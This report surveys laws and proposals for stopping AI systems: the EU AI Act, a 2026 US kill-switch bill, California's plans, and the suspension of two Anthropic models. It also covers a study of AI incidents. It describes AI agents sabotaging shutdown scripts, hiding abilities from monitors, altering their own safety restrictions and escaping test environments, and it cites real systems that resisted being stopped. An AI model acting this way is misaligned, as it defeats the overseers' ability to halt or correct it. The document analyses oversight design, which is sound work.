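Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider must build this in, and the deployer, the organisation using the system, assigns the people who would press the button. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

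The EU AI Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority can press the stop button. Article 14 doesn't require the stop mechanism to be independent of the AI system. Recital 73 comes closest, calling for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and doesn't create a duty. The constraints it describes are also inside the AI system, whereas a reactor's protection system is outside the equipment it stops.

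Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for, such as hiring or critical infrastructure, so an agent that maintains an ordinary company's software may not qualify. Separately, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

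A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties from the original developer, even if that developer still runs the underlying model. Perez points out that the duty to act may then fall on the company less able to stop the system.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the federal government direct power to order a running AI system to stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

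1. stop the model from producing outputs
2. end users' access to the system
3. suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
4. shut the system down.

DHS could order any of these steps, or another proportionate one, once it had determined that a covered incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds and excludes anything that happens in structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
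- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer, so the company could wait a week with the order still in force. If DHS didn't answer, the order would stand. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

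A company could be penalized up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, 25 days of defiance would cost $500 million, which is the minimum revenue for a company to be covered by the bill.

The bill would count sabotaging a shutdown as an incident, but it doesn't require a shutdown mechanism that the AI system can't sabotage. A developer whose own agent maintains the repository holding the shutdown script could still meet the requirement for a "technical capability" as long as the script worked. If the agent then disabled the script to avoid a shutdown, the developer would have 15 days to report it. The standards that the bill tells DHS to publish could recommend separating the shutdown mechanism from the AI system, but they would be voluntary.

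| | US nuclear rules | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from the system it stops | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Works despite any single failure | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Checks before an emergency | Operators must be able to test it in use | None required | The provider must document it before sale |
| Safe state | Required, or another state shown to be acceptable | DHS must consider backups and disruption | Required but not defined |
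| Restart | Needs a deliberate act | No rule | No rule |
| The state can order a stop | Yes | Yes, after a covered incident | No, though other articles allow a recall |

The bill's sponsors say it addresses two events from the summer of 2026, the Hugging Face intrusion and the government's action against two Anthropic models. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the government "had to awkwardly use an export law" against the Anthropic models. Yet the bill might not have applied to either event. The intrusion began in a test, and the bill excludes structured testing, though DHS could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left their controlled environment. In the Anthropic case, the government objected to a way around the models' safeguards, which doesn't clearly fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident.

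The House referred the bill to its subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and it had not become law by October, according to Perez. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. In September, the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

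### California and Britain

California came close to requiring an off switch in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and every modified version they controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability in some circumstances, and developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

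Two years later, Newsom revived the idea in an executive order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting report came out on 18 November 2026. Its main proposals are that the state set safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

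That authority would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to show that they could shut their models down, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

Requiring a demonstration is stricter than the federal bill, but its value depends on the test. The governor's summary calls for "verified risk-containment protocols" and doesn't mention separation. An inspector might only watch the company stop a model that isn't resisting. A better test would trace the model's permissions and check whether any of them would let it reach the shutdown system.

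These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to turn them into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. It quotes the objection that the systems to fear would come from the United States. A British switch would have little power over an agent on American servers, but it could stop one running in a British data centre.

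### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Without a kill-switch law, the United States has already stopped two AI models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies had access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

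On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The government cited a demonstrated bypass of Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass. Fable was back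 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Shutting the models down was fairly easy technically, because Anthropic could refuse requests to its own models and neither model was trying to stay on. The legal process worked badly. The government used a power designed to control exports, so an order about foreigners cut off Americans too. It never published the order or its legal basis, so outsiders could not easily judge the decision. The staged return was more careful than anything the AI laws require, since almost none of them specify what a company must fix before it restarts a system.

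### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez also studied what happens when AI systems cause harm. He used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue with 1,480 incidents at the time, and set 80 aside to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed in advance, which included judging some cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

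In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a product afterwards didn't count. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from companies, platforms, officials and courts.

Of the 972 cases where no stop occurred, 340 had one available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Perez classed the missing element as legal or institutional in 506 cases and technical in 126. But for agentic systems, 30 gaps were technical and 5 were legal.

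That result supports laws requiring companies to build a working stop, but it is weak evidence about software agents. Vehicles and robots account for 23 of the 30 technical gaps, and software agents for six. The data also predates the Hugging Face intrusion. Perez found only two systems that resisted being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the Grok chatbot, which resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it in 2025.

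The classifications are uncertain too. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they would often have agreed by luck, because most cases had no stop. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for this question, which implies that the models would have agreed in about 63% of cases by chance. On whether a stop was feasible, they agreed in 60% of cases, with a kappa of 0.32. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen mainly from the harder ones, and changed five.

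The share of legal gaps is large partly because one rule counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. The database also contains only publicly reported incidents. A company that stops an agent before it does any damage has little reason to report it, so the true share of dangerous systems that nobody stops may be lower than 80%.

### Four possible holders

| Holder | What it can stop | Main risks |
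|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its model, for every customer | Stopping costs it money and reputation, so it may wait too long |
| Customer | Its own agent, tools and credentials | Staff who depend on the agent may hesitate, and other customers' agents keep running |
| Cloud provider | The machines and connections it rents out | It may not recognise harmful work, or may cut off other users |
| State | Whatever the law lets it order others to stop | It may act late, too broadly or for political reasons |

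The developer can act most widely, but the law often lets it judge its own models. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, companies decide whether their models' risks are acceptable. A customer such as a bank or hospital may notice harm first, but it can't inspect the model and relies on what the developer tells it. Cloud providers directly control the machines, but no AI law in Perez's survey requires them to stop an agent. He proposes an emergency power to order cloud providers, and the services that host models or carry agents' requests, to interrupt a specified activity.

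As with voting rules for reactor sensors, letting any one of the four stop an agent alone means fewer missed dangers but more needless stops. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a real danger and a 2% chance per year of stopping the agent for nothing. If they judge independently,

P(all miss the danger) = 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

P(at least one needless stop in a year) = 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%

But if all four rely on the developer's report, the chance of missing the danger would stay close to 30%. EU rules increase this dependence by requiring deployers to report a serious incident to the provider before the authorities. Perez recommends telling both at the same time.

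### Independent people

A company could put the shutdown system completely out of an AI agent's reach and still let the executive responsible for the agent's revenue veto every shutdown. US nuclear rules have long addressed this problem by requiring that staff who check quality have enough independence from cost and schedule. The EU AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority, but it doesn't require them to be independent of the team that runs the system.

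Outside auditors also have a conflict of interest if the companies they examine choose them. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. California's report recommends licensing auditors and considering whether state officials should assign them. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

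In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and giving them employee-level access and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to the idea. These evaluators could give officials and customers a second source of information, but the arrangement depends on contracts and doesn't settle who may stop a model that is already causing harm.

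### Misuse of the power to stop

A government can also use the power to stop an AI system to control what people read or write. China's 2023 rules require AI providers to stop generating illegal content when they discover it, and let regulators suspend a service that refuses to make corrections. Perez describes these rules as built for information control. Elsewhere, a government might use an emergency power to punish a company that had criticised it. Private holders can abuse the power too. A cloud provider that sells its own models, for example, could gain from cutting off a competitor's agent.

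Perez proposes that each emergency order specify the activity it stops, the reasons, and the conditions for restarting. The order would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary, and affected companies could seek prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for appeals but sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for restarting.

An expiry date on a shutdown order prevents officials from keeping a company shut down by doing nothing. But it conflicts with the reactor rule that a system stays off until someone deliberately restarts it. If officials missed the deadline, a dangerous agent might resume work before anyone had checked it. A law could avoid this by restoring the company's right to run the agent when the order expired, but requiring the agent to stay off until a named person had checked the repair and approved the restart.
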